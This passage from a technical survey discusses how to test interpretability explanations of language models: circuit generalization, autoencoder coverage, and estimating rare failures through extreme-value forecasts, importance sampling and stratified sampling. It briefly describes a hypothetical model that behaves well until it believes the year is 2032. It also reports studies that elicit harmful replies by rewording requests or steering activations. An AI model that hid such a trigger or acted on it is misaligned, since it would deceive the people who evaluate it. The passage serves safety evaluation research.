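The model may use more than one method even on the original prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces circuits one prompt at a time, using two orders of the names and 15 wordings. The circuits fall into groups by prompt format. When the receiver's name comes second, as in "John and Mary", the circuit relies on features that pick out the second item in a pair. When that name comes first, the circuit uses more general cues, such as parallel structure. The paper traces only prompts that the model completed correctly, so the results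 do not cover its mistakes.

Results for subject–verb agreement are also mixed. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit that works with new words, other templates and naturalistic sentences, but not when an adverb comes just before the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet probably". This suggests that part of the circuit works only directly after a noun phrase. Wu and colleagues report a more serious failure. They tried to use a circuit from one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs in another, but the model shifted towards singular verbs instead.

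Circuits found on different inputs can have different parts and still work well on each other's inputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared prompts with common and rare words, and found that circuits from one group retained 81% to 99% of their effect on the other. Overlap between circuits is therefore a poor substitute for testing an explanation directly on the new inputs.

Some changes to an input look small to people but affect which parts of a model are used. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 groups by how many digits each number has, from one to eight. For each group, Sun ranked the connections in the language model Gemma-2-2B by how much they mattered. Groups with similar rankings formed about five families, such as problems with equally long numbers and problems with a longer first number. Swapping the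 two numbers also changed the model's accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

The number of families depends on how similar two rankings have to be. Requiring a correlation of 0.4 gives one family, and requiring a correlation close to 1 gives 64. The results are still a reason to test an explanation of addition on numbers of different lengths.

### Autoencoders on other kinds of text

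Researchers often train an autoencoder on one kind of text and use it on another. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 study of harmful behaviour in OpenAI models, used an autoencoder trained on the GPT-4o base model with documents like those in its pretraining data. The researchers then applied it to conversations with later versions of the model. Both the text and the model had changed, so a reconstruction score on the original documents would not show how well the autoencoder covers the conversations.

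*Line of Sight* (2025) compares results on two kinds of input for a model that reads images as well as text. On held-out data similar to the autoencoder's training data, which was mostly image captions, the fraction of loss recovered was about as good as in research on text-only models. On multiple-choice questions about images, replacing the image activations with reconstructions slightly lowered the model's accuracy. The researchers attribute the drop to the difference between captions and harder questions. The small drop is encouraging, but accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, so it does not measure how often the model gives the same answer with and without the replacement.

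In a case study of the direction in a model's activations that is linked to refusing requests, Kissane and colleagues concluded that autoencoders depend heavily on their training data (cited in Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*). A team that wants to explain refusals should therefore measure coverage on requests that the model refuses, even if the autoencoder scores well on web text.

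### Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs

Two explanations can fit all the available data and still give different predictions for new inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from machine translation, in which a system's choice of gender might depend on gender directly or use a person's profession as a proxy. Both explanations hold up when researchers repeat the analysis, and only a test under changed conditions can tell them apart.

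Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets, deliberately using training data that fit two different rules. Half of the training strings were properly nested, and the other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore label every string correctly by checking the nesting or just by counting. On these strings, both rules would have a coverage of 100% for a model that makes no mistakes. But the rules disagree on every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as "))((".

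All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On 1,000 strings of the new type, some followed the nesting rule and others the counting rule. A small group classified strings by the first bracket alone. That rule would have mislabelled half of the unbalanced strings in the familiar data, so these models must have relied on something else there. Measuring coverage on familiar strings does not reveal this switch.

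The models' attention patterns gave some indication of how they would handle new strings. Some models had a head whose attention distinguished positions where the string so far contained more closing brackets than opening ones, and these models were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new strings. Li and colleagues found a similar link in 79 models that turn statements into questions.

However, these heads do not necessarily carry out the rule. When Li and colleagues made every head spread its attention evenly, models with the type of head most common on new strings followed the nesting rule more closely. About a quarter of the heads of this type on familiar strings behaved differently on new ones. The same ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings had a correlation of just 0.24. An ablation test on familiar inputs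 can therefore make a part look unimportant even if the model depends on it for other inputs.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, had more success with causal explanations. They wanted to predict whether a model's answer to a new input is correct. In one of their five tasks, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. The explanation is that the model compares the price with each limit and combines the results. To check whether this still applies to a new input, they:

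1. find where the model stores the results of the comparisons, using familiar inputs
2. copy the stored results from the new input into the model's runs on familiar inputs that it answers correctly
3. measure how strongly those runs now favour the answer that the model gave to the new input.

If they favour it strongly, the model probably handled the new input in the same way, so its answer is more likely to be right. Huang and colleagues tested this on changed inputs, for example with lira signs in place of dollar signs or names from another language. They scored each prediction method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Their method improved this score by an average of 13.84% over earlier methods.

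Pîslar and colleagues left open how to tell whether an explanation applies to an untested input, and this method partly solves that problem. But it needs a known mechanism, and researchers have identified only part of one for the more open-ended of the five tasks. Li and colleagues also predict which rule each of many models has learned, while Huang and colleagues predict which of one model's answers are right. A company with a single large model is closer to Huang and colleagues' situation.

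Prediction is harder for difficult reasoning. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) sets up a competition on olympiad mathematics. Entrants are given a problem that a model solves and must predict from the model's internal activity whether it will also solve altered versions, such as a geometry problem with different side lengths. In early tests on a model with eight billion parameters, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations was right 58% of the time and one based on the model's confidence was right 69% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The 58% figure had an uncertainty of 7.5 points, so it is only weak evidence that the first classifier does better than guessing.

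### An earlier case from neuroscience

Neuroscientists met similar problems when studying V1, the first area of the cerebral cortex to process signals from the eyes. By 2005 they had a widely accepted model in which each V1 neuron takes a fixed weighted sum of the light and dark in a small part of the image, and a few simple operations turn that sum into a firing rate. Bruno Olshausen and David Field estimated that as much as 85% of what V1 does was still unexplained.

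*Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* (Carandini, 2005) sets out the two parts of an estimate of how much remains unexplained. Researchers may have missed up to 60% of the neurons because they searched for cells with a tiny electrode, which tends to find the ones that fire often. For the neurons they did study, the models explained only 30% to 40% of the variation in responses to natural scenes. Multiplying the remaining 40% of neurons by 30% to 40% gives 12% to 16% explained, which leaves about 85% unexplained.

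The calculation assumes that the standard model explains nothing about the missed neurons. If it explained them half as well as the others, the total would rise to roughly 25%. Some of the unexplained variation is noise, since a neuron's response to the same image varies. In one study that allowed for this noise, a model predicted about 40% of the predictable variation.

The choice of images mattered as well as the choice of cells. *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception* points out that most experiments had used spots, bars and striped patterns, which are easy to control but cover a very small range of what animals see. Testing every image is impossible, because there are more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible images of even eight by eight pixels, according to lecture slides by Olshausen. When researchers fitted one model to responses to striped patterns and another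 to responses to natural images, each model predicted responses better for the kind of image it was fitted to.

In Carandini's review, the contributors agreed that a good model should predict responses to natural scenes, but disagreed about when to use such scenes. Some preferred to build a model with simple images and keep natural ones for the final test. Others wanted to use natural scenes from the start, because simple images might never reveal the right kind of model. Researchers who study language models face the same choice between prompts built from templates and inputs from real use.

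Later recordings supported the concern about biased samples. Lab Manager's *Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way Scientists Thought, Study Finds* describes an analysis of 60,000 neurons, recorded with a method that also picks up cells with weaker responses. Fewer than 10% of the 60,000 followed the textbook model. About two thirds of the rest responded reliably to something, but more selectively than the model predicts. The remaining third did not respond reliably to any image in the experiment.

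## Rare behaviours that an average hides

Even on a perfectly representative sample of inputs, an average reveals almost nothing about rare behaviour. In the earlier example, risky requests make up 0.1% of inputs, and the explanation matches the model on 10% of them. Raising that to 100% would increase coverage only from 94.33% to 94.42%. Raising agreement on prose from 96% to 96.1% would increase coverage by the same amount.

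A group that makes up a share w of the inputs can change coverage by at most w. When w is small, sampling error easily hides the difference. With 1,000 conversations, the margin of error is about 1.5 points, and reducing it to 0.09 points would take about 255,000 conversations.

Average loss can also hide rare errors. Suppose a replacement model's loss is 5 nats higher than the original model's on one token in a million, so it gives each of those tokens less than a hundredth of the probability that the original did. The average loss rises by only 0.000005 nats. For the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, this would lower the fraction of loss recovered by 0.00006 percentage points, with a uniform guess as the baseline. Yet a service that generates a billion tokens a day would make the error about 1,000 times a day.

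### Features for rare concepts

There is evidence that explanations miss rare content first. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. To find out whether a concept had its own feature, they:

1. gave the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and noted the five most active features on the last token
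2. had the model write a description of what each of these features responds to
3. asked a person whether any description singled out the concept.

A description that mentioned only mid-20th-century physicists would not count, but one that added "especially Richard Feynman" just would.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But in the largest dictionary, the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

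They then studied 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. For each concept, they counted how often its name occurs in text similar to the autoencoders' training data. Common concepts were more likely to have a feature, and larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. In all three dictionaries, the chance of finding a feature passed 50% at a frequency slightly below this value:

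threshold frequency ≈ 1 / (number of live features)

A live feature is one that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Live features | 1 / live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | About 1.0 million | Once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | About 2.7 million | Once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | About 12 million | Once in 12 million tokens |

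When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of live features, the results for the three dictionaries fell on roughly the same S-shaped curve. They conclude that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion live features, over 80 times as many as their largest one had. The training data would have to grow in proportion if an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it.

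The count of live features may leave out rare ones. A feature that fires once in a billion tokens has a 1% chance of firing in a sample of 10 million, so it would usually count as dead. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary counted as dead, and some of these might just be rare.

The reconstruction may also represent a concept that has no feature of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. It is also unclear whether a concept's frequency in the language model's training data or in the autoencoder's is what matters, because the two datasets were very similar. If it is the autoencoder's, researchers could improve coverage of a rare subject by adding more text about it to that data.

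### Two accounts of what autoencoders leave unexplained

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes two possible reasons why autoencoders miss part of a model's structure. The model may use so many very rare features that the dictionary doesn't have room for them all. Or autoencoders may be wrong to treat each feature as a single direction, since a model might, for example, store the time of day as a position on a circle.

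These accounts lead to different forecasts for larger dictionaries. If every feature is a single direction, each new dictionary entry is best used to capture the most common feature still missing. A dictionary with N entries then captures N features, and larger dictionaries capture progressively rarer ones.

If some common features are curved, an autoencoder may lower its loss by using new entries to describe them more finely, without learning any rare features. Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling as dozens of entries divided the circle into shorter and shorter arcs.

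To work out when this happens, they assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that the loss on a feature with n entries is proportional to 1/n^β. If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, it grows more slowly:

features found ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the exponent is 0.8, so a dictionary 100 times larger would find only about 40 times as many features. A single curved feature can cause the problem. In one simulation, only the most common feature was curved, and a dictionary with 100 million entries found 3 million features.

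Researchers can't tell from the loss alone which forecast is right, because under both the loss falls smoothly as the dictionary grows. The results for Claude 3 Sonnet fit the first forecast, since the threshold frequency fell in step with the growth in live features. But they cover only a twelvefold range of sizes, and in the simulation the curved feature took over only once the dictionary was large.

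Michaud and colleagues leave the question open because nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of a language model's features. One of their experiments suggests that curved features may not use up many dictionary entries. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre of the circle, adding entries soon stopped lowering the loss, so the rest of the dictionary would be free for rare features.

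The answer affects how researchers should look for rare behaviour. If the missing features are single directions, a large enough dictionary would eventually include them, though OpenAI has suggested that this could take billions or trillions of features. If curved features take up most of the new entries in a larger dictionary, a different kind of autoencoder might help more than a bigger one.

### What a sample without failures rules out

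Researchers can also look for rare failures directly, by counting them in a random sample. The difficulty comes when they find none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln 0.05 / n ≈ 3/n

If a test of 1,000 inputs finds no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. That is three times the share of risky requests in the running example, and 37% of samples that size would contain no risky requests. If a test of a million inputs finds no failures, the rate could still be as high as three in a million, so a service that handles a billion requests a day could have 3,000 failures a day.

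The same bound applies to an explanation that matches the model on every input in a sample. In both cases, the bound assumes that the inputs are independent and come from the distribution of interest, and that the test detects every failure. If the test detects only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

When the true failure rate is far below 1/n, a sample of n inputs almost always contains no failures. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that such a sample can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. They argue that such small probabilities matter because a model may process far more inputs in use than in training, and because a change in the inputs, such as an attack by a user, can make a rare failure much more common.

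Researchers who can recognise the rare inputs in advance can test more of them. Failures are harder to study when researchers can't reproduce the trigger. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice other inconsistencies, such as the wrong president. Hilton suggests randomising many such details, in the hope that a few of the articles would convince the model. A good estimation method could then detect that the failure has a nonzero probability on these articles, even if nobody found one that triggers it.

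### Forecasts from the worst queries in a sample

A sample without failures is still useful if researchers measure how likely each query was to cause one. Because a model usually picks tokens partly at random, it may occasionally comply with a request that it nearly always refuses. Jones, Tong and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given behaviour (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025). They used the highest elicitation probabilities in a small sample of queries to forecast the highest one among many more queries.

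One method converts each elicitation probability p, the probability that a query produces the behaviour, into a score, −ln(−ln p). It then fits a straight line through the ten highest scores in the sample, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least as high, and extends the line to smaller shares. The method relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, according to which the tails of many distributions are roughly straight on such a scale.

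In an invented example, suppose that the top 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% have one of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, or by a factor of 1.5. On a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

| Number of queries | Approximate highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | Sample |
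| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Sample |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The team used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. In most of the tests, the behaviour was a single fixed sentence with harmful content, because calculating the probability of a fixed sentence takes little compute.

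The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the ten highest scores.

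The risk from many queries together can be high even if no single query is dangerous:

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk from 1,000 queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

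A smaller test used replies sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and any reply containing a certain keyword counted as harmful. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

These results support forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as in the sample, if the new queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test the method on a different distribution. The method also assumes that the rest of the tail can be predicted from the ten highest scores. A model whose behaviour changes only in 2032 might show no sign of this in its scores.

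### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, researchers draw from a substitute distribution on which failures are more common, then weight the results to correct for this. If p(x) is the probability of an input in the original distribution and q(x) its probability in the substitute, then

estimated failure rate = the average of p(x)/q(x) × failure(x)

where failure(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

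Suppose a model fails only on inputs that contain phrase A or phrase B, each of which occurs in one input in two million. The failure rate is one in a million. Researchers who know only about phrase A put it into 10% of their test inputs, so each failure it causes gets a weight of 0.0000005/0.1, or 0.000005. In 1,000 inputs they find about 100 failures and estimate a rate of 100 × 0.000005/1,000, or one in two million. They would have needed about 100 million inputs to find as many failures by ordinary sampling.

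But their estimate is only half the true rate, because they almost never test phrase B. If B occurs in one test input in a billion, a failure it causes has a weight of 500. One such failure among the 1,000 inputs would raise the estimate to about 50%. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage: if the substitute distribution neglects part of the rare event, the estimate can become extremely unstable or collapse, even though the test finds many failures. Researchers who don't know all the causes of a failure can therefore get a stable but wrong estimate.

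Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to whole replies. They first showed how much one can miss by looking at a single reply. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick them into complying, and used a classifier to judge the replies.

| Model | Requests with a harmful reply when the model always picks the most likely token | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 random ones |
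|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For most of the affected requests, the model gives harmful replies only when it picks some less likely tokens. A coverage test that compares only the most likely tokens would therefore miss these replies.

Angell and colleagues used an unsafe version of each model as the substitute distribution. They made it by adding to the model's activations a direction that makes harmful replies more likely. They then sampled replies from the unsafe version and weighted each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary replies but took 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 replies, for example, they could estimate probabilities of around one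 in 10,000.

The team also had another language model reword most of the requests in 25 ways. Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful reply to one question, about how to spread xenophobic attitudes. For the rewording most likely to get one, the chance was 19%. Ordinary sampling can easily check the 19% figure, but 10,000 replies are far too few to confirm the one-in-a-million estimate. Still, the difference is large enough to show that a result for one wording is a poor guide to results for others.

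Angell and colleagues used the estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to accurately forecast the worst case among the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so many requests probably had versions in both groups, which would make forecasting easier than for new requests. The method also requires access to a model's weights and depends on the classifier used to judge the replies.

### A benchmark with known probabilities

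To compare estimation methods, researchers need rare events whose true probabilities they know. Wu and Hilton created a benchmark of these using three small transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined eight input distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, and drew each token independently. The rare event was that a chosen token, such as "tree", had the highest logit.

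The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution and picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens. The reference probabilities, measured from the 4.3 billion inputs, are also rough for the rarest tokens, since a one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in that many inputs.

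Two of the methods use importance sampling. One makes each input token more likely if it tends to raise the target's logit, but treats the tokens separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk that favours inputs with a high target logit, so it can also find combinations of tokens.

The other two methods estimate the probability from the model's internal numbers, without needing an input that triggers the event. The simpler one fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit. The other splits each activation just before the output into two parts, a and b, and combines every a with every b. With n activations, this gives n² artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. This method assumes that a and b are independent.

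Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p as follows:

error score = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores only 1.4. An estimate of zero gives an infinite score, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities.

Both importance sampling methods did better than the method that recombines activations, which did better than the normal distribution. The normal distribution was barely better than a constant guess. Of the two importance sampling methods, the one that treats tokens separately did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

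In practice, nobody would know the probabilities needed for the adjustment. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero, so they could use the raw estimates. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and estimated the probability as zero. Recombining activations avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

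Parulekar and Liu added a method that estimates the probability of the rare event in stages. It starts with many artificial activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes slightly altered copies of them and repeats. The estimate is the product of the shares kept at each stage. For example, if each of six stages keeps one activation in ten, the estimate is one in a million.

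The best method depended on how much underestimates counted relative to overestimates. When they counted about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because its estimates were usually too high. The new method also assumes a distribution of activations, and some of its estimates were far too low where that distribution didn't fit the tail.

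All these results concern single tokens in small models. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since anyone worried about one token could filter it out. But they define the problem for any yes-or-no property of an output, so researchers could in principle estimate how often a replacement model disagrees with the original.

### Estimates without random samples

Knowing a model's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and ordinary sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to find a single case. Estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them would need only about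 three million. This method works only if the conditions are independent. If two of them always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻¹², a million times higher than the estimate.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses no samples. The method starts from the distribution of the inputs and uses the network's weights to approximate statistics of the activations, layer by layer. These include averages, variances and measures of how far the activations depart from a normal distribution. It then uses the last layer's statistics to estimate the probability of an unusually high output.

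They tested this on MLPs with four hidden layers of 256 units and random weights, using about as much computation as 5,695 ordinary samples would take. The error was below 30% for an event with a probability of about one in 570,000, which that many samples would almost always miss. The method remained better than all the alternatives they tried until the probabilities were nearly 100 times lower than that.

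The method's accuracy drops as networks get deeper. The most detailed version did worse than ordinary sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. The method also needs inputs that follow a simple formula, and it works reliably only for random weights. Training gives a language model's weights a structure that the calculation does not account for. Wu and colleagues expect that a version for trained networks would probably need a record of how training produced the weights.

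## Stratified sampling

When researchers can recognise a rare group of inputs in advance, they can make sure they sample enough of it. They divide all the inputs into non-overlapping groups, or strata, and draw a separate random sample of whatever size they need from each.

Let W be a stratum's share of all inputs, and let p̂ be the share of the sampled inputs from that stratum on which the explanation matches the model. Then

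estimated coverage = W₁p̂₁ + W₂p̂₂ + W₃p̂₃ + …

The weights describe the whole population of inputs, not the sample, so taking extra inputs from one stratum does not distort the total. If p is the true agreement in a stratum and n is the number of inputs drawn from it, then

variance = W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ + …

The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. The margins of error given earlier are about two standard errors. Because the formula squares the weights, a very rare stratum adds almost nothing to the uncertainty of the total, even if the sample contains few inputs from it.

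### The running example with 1,000 inputs

In the running example, a simple random sample of 1,000 inputs contains about 900 pieces of prose, 99 of code and one risky request. The standard error of the total is √(0.943 × 0.057/1,000), or 0.73 percentage points. But a single risky request can't show whether the explanation matches the model on 10% of such requests or 90%.

Suppose the researchers instead take 500 pieces of prose, 300 of code and 200 risky requests. If agreement in the sample equals the true rates, they get these results:

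| Inputs | Weight | Sampled | Matches | Agreement | Standard error of the group's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 90% | 500 | 480 | 96% | 0.9 points |
| Code | 9.9% | 300 | 240 | 80% | 2.3 points |
| Rare risky requests | 0.1% | 200 | 20 | 10% | 2.1 points |
| Weighted total | 100% | 1,000 | | 94.33% | 0.82 points |

The explanation matches the model on 740 of the 1,000 sampled inputs, and weighting each stratum by its share of real use gives an estimated coverage of 94.33%. The unweighted 74% is not an estimate of coverage, because a fifth of the sample consists of requests that make up a thousandth of real use.

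The overall estimate is slightly less precise than before, about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 790 inputs. But the researchers now know the agreement on risky requests to within about two percentage points. They would have needed about 200,000 inputs to find 200 such requests by simple random sampling.

### Dividing the sample among the strata

The best division depends on which figure matters most. In proportional allocation, each stratum gets the same share of the sample as it has of all inputs. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the most precise total for a fixed sample size. It sets

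n for a stratum ∝ W × √(p(1 − p))

so it takes more inputs from strata that are large or where agreement is close to 50%.

| Method | Prose | Code | Risky | Standard error of the total | Standard error for risky requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 900 | 99 | 1 | 0.71 points | 30 points |
| Neyman | 816 | 183 | 1 | 0.68 points | 30 points |
| Extra risky requests | 500 | 300 | 200 | 0.82 points | 2.1 points |

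Neyman allocation still samples only one risky request, because it minimises only the error of the overall estimate. Researchers who want to measure a rare group must set a minimum sample size for it. For a standard error of two percentage points, they need 225 inputs if agreement is 10%, but 625 if it is 50%. Since they don't know the agreement beforehand, they can plan for 50% or run a small pilot test. If some inputs cost more to test, as long agent runs do, they can divide each stratum's share by the square root of its cost per input. A stratum whose inputs cost four times as much then gets half as many as it otherwise would.

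### Reporting the total and the groups

Readers need both the weighted total and the group figures. If agreement on risky requests fell from 10% to zero, the total would barely change, but the figure for that group would drop by almost five standard errors. A reader who saw only the 10% might think the explanation useless, although it accounts for most of what the model does in ordinary use.

Researchers should publish the weights too, because errors in them can matter as much as sampling error. If code made up 15% of inputs instead of 9.9%, and the share of prose fell by the same amount, coverage would be 93.5%, a change of 0.8 points, which is about as large as the standard error.

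As with any sample without failures, a perfect score in a small stratum doesn't prove that the mismatch rate is zero. By the 3/n bound, 200 matches out of 200 are still consistent with a mismatch rate of up to 1.5%.

### Choosing the strata

A division into strata is useful if agreement differs between the groups, or if one group matters for its own sake. Some common options are:

| Basis for the strata | What it can reveal | Difficulty |
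|---|---|---|
| Topic | An explanation that works for sport but not for medicine | Many conversations cover several topics |
| Language | An explanation of English text that fails on French | Some inputs mix languages |
| Task | Different mechanisms for copying, translation and arithmetic | Users rarely label their tasks |
| Length | Errors that build up over a long reply | Long inputs cost more to test |
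| Possible harm | Poor agreement on requests the model should refuse | Finding the requests takes a classifier or human readers |
| The model's uncertainty | Close decisions, which a small error can reverse | The original model has to run on every candidate input |
| Strength of an internal activation | A description that holds only when a feature is strongly active | Each feature needs its own strata |

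Stratifying by several variables at once leaves few inputs in each stratum. Ten topics, five languages and four lengths make 200 strata, so a sample of 1,000 inputs would provide only five for each. Researchers also have to assign inputs to strata without knowing whether the explanation matched the model's behaviour. Otherwise they could put all the failures in one stratum and report perfect agreement in the others.

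Classifier errors are a particular problem for rare groups. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of risky requests but also flags 1% of harmless inputs. Only about 8% of the flagged inputs would be risky, because harmless inputs are far more common. Agreement in the flagged stratum would then be about 87%, even though agreement on the risky requests is only 10%. The weighted total would still be correct if the weights were the shares of flagged and unflagged inputs, but the 87% figure would hide the low agreement on risky requests. To avoid this, people could read the flagged inputs and score the risky ones separately.

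### Behaviour that nobody thought of

The main objection to stratified sampling is that researchers can only create strata for behaviours they have thought of. If an unusual phrase in one of 100,000 pieces of prose makes the model behave strangely, and no stratum exists for it, a sample with 500 pieces of prose has only a 0.5% chance of including it. Under proportional allocation, the sample would have 900 pieces of prose and a 0.9% chance. Both chances are small, but sampling known risks more heavily makes unknown ones slightly harder to find.

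Researchers can instead let software form the groups. They convert each input into a list of numbers, such as the model's activations, cluster inputs with similar numbers, and use the clusters as strata. This can find groups that nobody would have listed. But inputs containing the unusual phrase would get their own cluster only if the phrase changed the numbers enough, and a typical clustering method would probably put a few odd inputs into a large neighbouring cluster.

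Another approach is to choose inputs that differ as much as possible. In farthest-point sampling, each new input is the one farthest from all those already chosen. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared this method with random selection in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, but they were choosing data to train autoencoders, not to measure coverage, so their results are only indirect evidence here.

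One study trained four types of autoencoder on three language models, using 1%, 5% or 10% of a stream of 500 million activations. With random selection, the fraction of loss recovered stayed closer to that of an autoencoder trained on the full stream, but with farthest-point sampling, written descriptions of the features scored higher in 79% of matched comparisons.

The two methods selected quite different activations. In the language model Gemma-2-2B, the 1% of activation vectors chosen by farthest-point sampling were on average 29% longer than those in the full stream. The randomly chosen ones had the same average length as the full stream.

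A diverse selection is therefore unrepresentative, and an unweighted score on it would not estimate coverage in ordinary use. Researchers can't easily correct the score afterwards, because farthest-point sampling doesn't give each input a known chance of selection. They could instead use a diverse selection to find unfamiliar kinds of input, define strata for them, and then sample at random within each stratum. They would still need a stratum for all other inputs, with a reasonable share of the sample.

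### Descriptions judged on the strongest activations

Researchers have tested written descriptions of neurons and features on uneven samples without applying sampling weights. A description predicts when a feature will fire, so researchers can test the description at different activation strengths. Many tests have concentrated on the strongest activations, which are a small minority.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in the MLPs of GPT-2 XL. According to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random 64-token excerpts. For each neuron, they then gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations and had it write a short description.

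GPT-4 used each description to predict the neuron's activation at every token in ten excerpts, five containing top activations and five chosen at random. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that top activations were included because most neurons fire rarely, so a small random sample gives little information about when they do.

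OpenAI's announcement of the work reports that the descriptions of over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, meaning that they account for most of the neurons' "top-activating behavior". The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly.

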